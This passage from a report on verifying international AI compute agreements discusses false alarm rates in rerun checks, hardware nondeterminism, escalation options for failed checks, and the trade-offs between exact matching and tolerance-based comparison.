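With a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the level NCAR aims for, 1,000 checks of honest records lead to five accusations on average. The chance of at least one is 99.3%. If one in 1,000 records is false and the check always catches it, the check raises about five false alarms for every real breach. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but at that pace a single GPU would set off about 1,000 a year.

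The verifier can require a second or third failure before it accuses anyone. If the failures are random and independent, the chance of two in a row is 0.005², or 1 in 40,000. FMA behaves differently. MPAS-A failed 88.37% of NCAR's tests on Derecho, and almost as often on the next try. These are the average numbers of accusations in 1,000 honest checks:

| Failures required | Random errors | Fixed difference, at the rate for FMA |
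|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 884 |
| Two in a row | 0.025 | 781 |
| Three in a row | 0.0001 | 690 |

Random errors change from one attempt to the next, but a hardware difference remains. If the calculation is deterministic on both machines, repeating it gives the same mismatch every time, so the verifier has to change the hardware instead, preferably to the operator's type of chip. Requiring a record to fail more than once also helps cheaters. A check that catches a false record 80% of the time catches it only 64% of the time if the record must fail twice independently.

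False alarms also undermine the 3/n rule, which applies only when every check passes. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, an honest operator would pass 300 checks in a row only 22% of the time, and would almost never pass 10,000. The verifier would instead have to compare the number of failures in 10,000 checks with the 50 expected by chance. It could then catch a cheater 95% of the time, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest operator, only if cheating affected at least about 0.26% of the records, compared with 0.03% if there were no false alarms.

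The verifier can respond to a failed check without accusing the operator. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest first asking the operator for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in arms control. The verifier could then take larger samples from the suspicious site, and after that ask to see more of the operator's information. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. That would give the experts more time, but it would be very disruptive if the alarm was false.

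They also recommend combining reruns with other evidence, such as power measurements, whistleblower reports and intelligence. This could help where reruns fail, because an employee can report a secret training run regardless of rounding differences.

How much doubt to accept is still a political decision. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from seismologists, who couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley gives an example in which both sides agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences would be. Even then, domestic opponents could use the remaining uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks.

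### Exact matches or tolerances

With exact matching, the negotiators don't have to agree on how large a difference is acceptable, and nobody can hide a message in the last digits. A false alarm also tends to have a definite cause, such as a batch size that the operator forgot to log, and a rerun with the right value removes it. Rivals could also check computations with cryptographic proofs of inference, the subject of Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), or with chips that certify their own computations. But according to Cankaya, proofs for language models also require the calculation to be deterministic.

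Exact matching requires the operator to disclose its exact hardware, software versions, custom code and division of work, all without error. One wrong entry can change a large share of the numbers. MLPerf's checker rejected a run because a setting was off by one. If 0.5% of an honest operator's logs contained such mistakes, exact matching would produce the same five accusations per 1,000 checks. So far, the evidence for exact reruns without slower software covers only inference on NVIDIA's chips.

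Checking results within a tolerance requires less cooperation than exact replay. Yao and colleagues emphasize that their protocol works across chips from different makers, without trusted hardware or changes to the operator's software. They think exact replay would slow computation substantially and require substantial engineering work. With tolerances, a verifier could use its own country's chips and would need to know much less about the operator's. Small mistakes in the logs would often do no harm. There would be some room for hidden messages, but it would be limited, and a treaty that aims only to prevent large secret training runs might be able to accept it.

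But someone has to measure how much results differ between honest runs on both sides' machines, and repeat the measurements when either side changes its chips or software. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods through research that both trust. These measurements would be a natural part of that research. Even a well-measured tolerance is of little use for checking a single answer from a model that uses 16-bit numbers.

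Exact matching looks like the better choice for inference on chips that both sides can obtain, because it removes most of the doubt with little extra work for the operator. For training on different kinds of chips, accepting results within a tolerance may be the only practical option for now.

A verifier could also combine the two methods by checking most of its sample on its own chips with a tolerance and rerunning a smaller part exactly on the operator's type of GPU. It should choose the smaller part at random. If it reran only the records that failed the first check, it would miss any changes the operator had kept within the tolerance. If 300 random exact reruns produced no mismatches, the verifier could be 95% confident that such changes affected less than 1% of the records.
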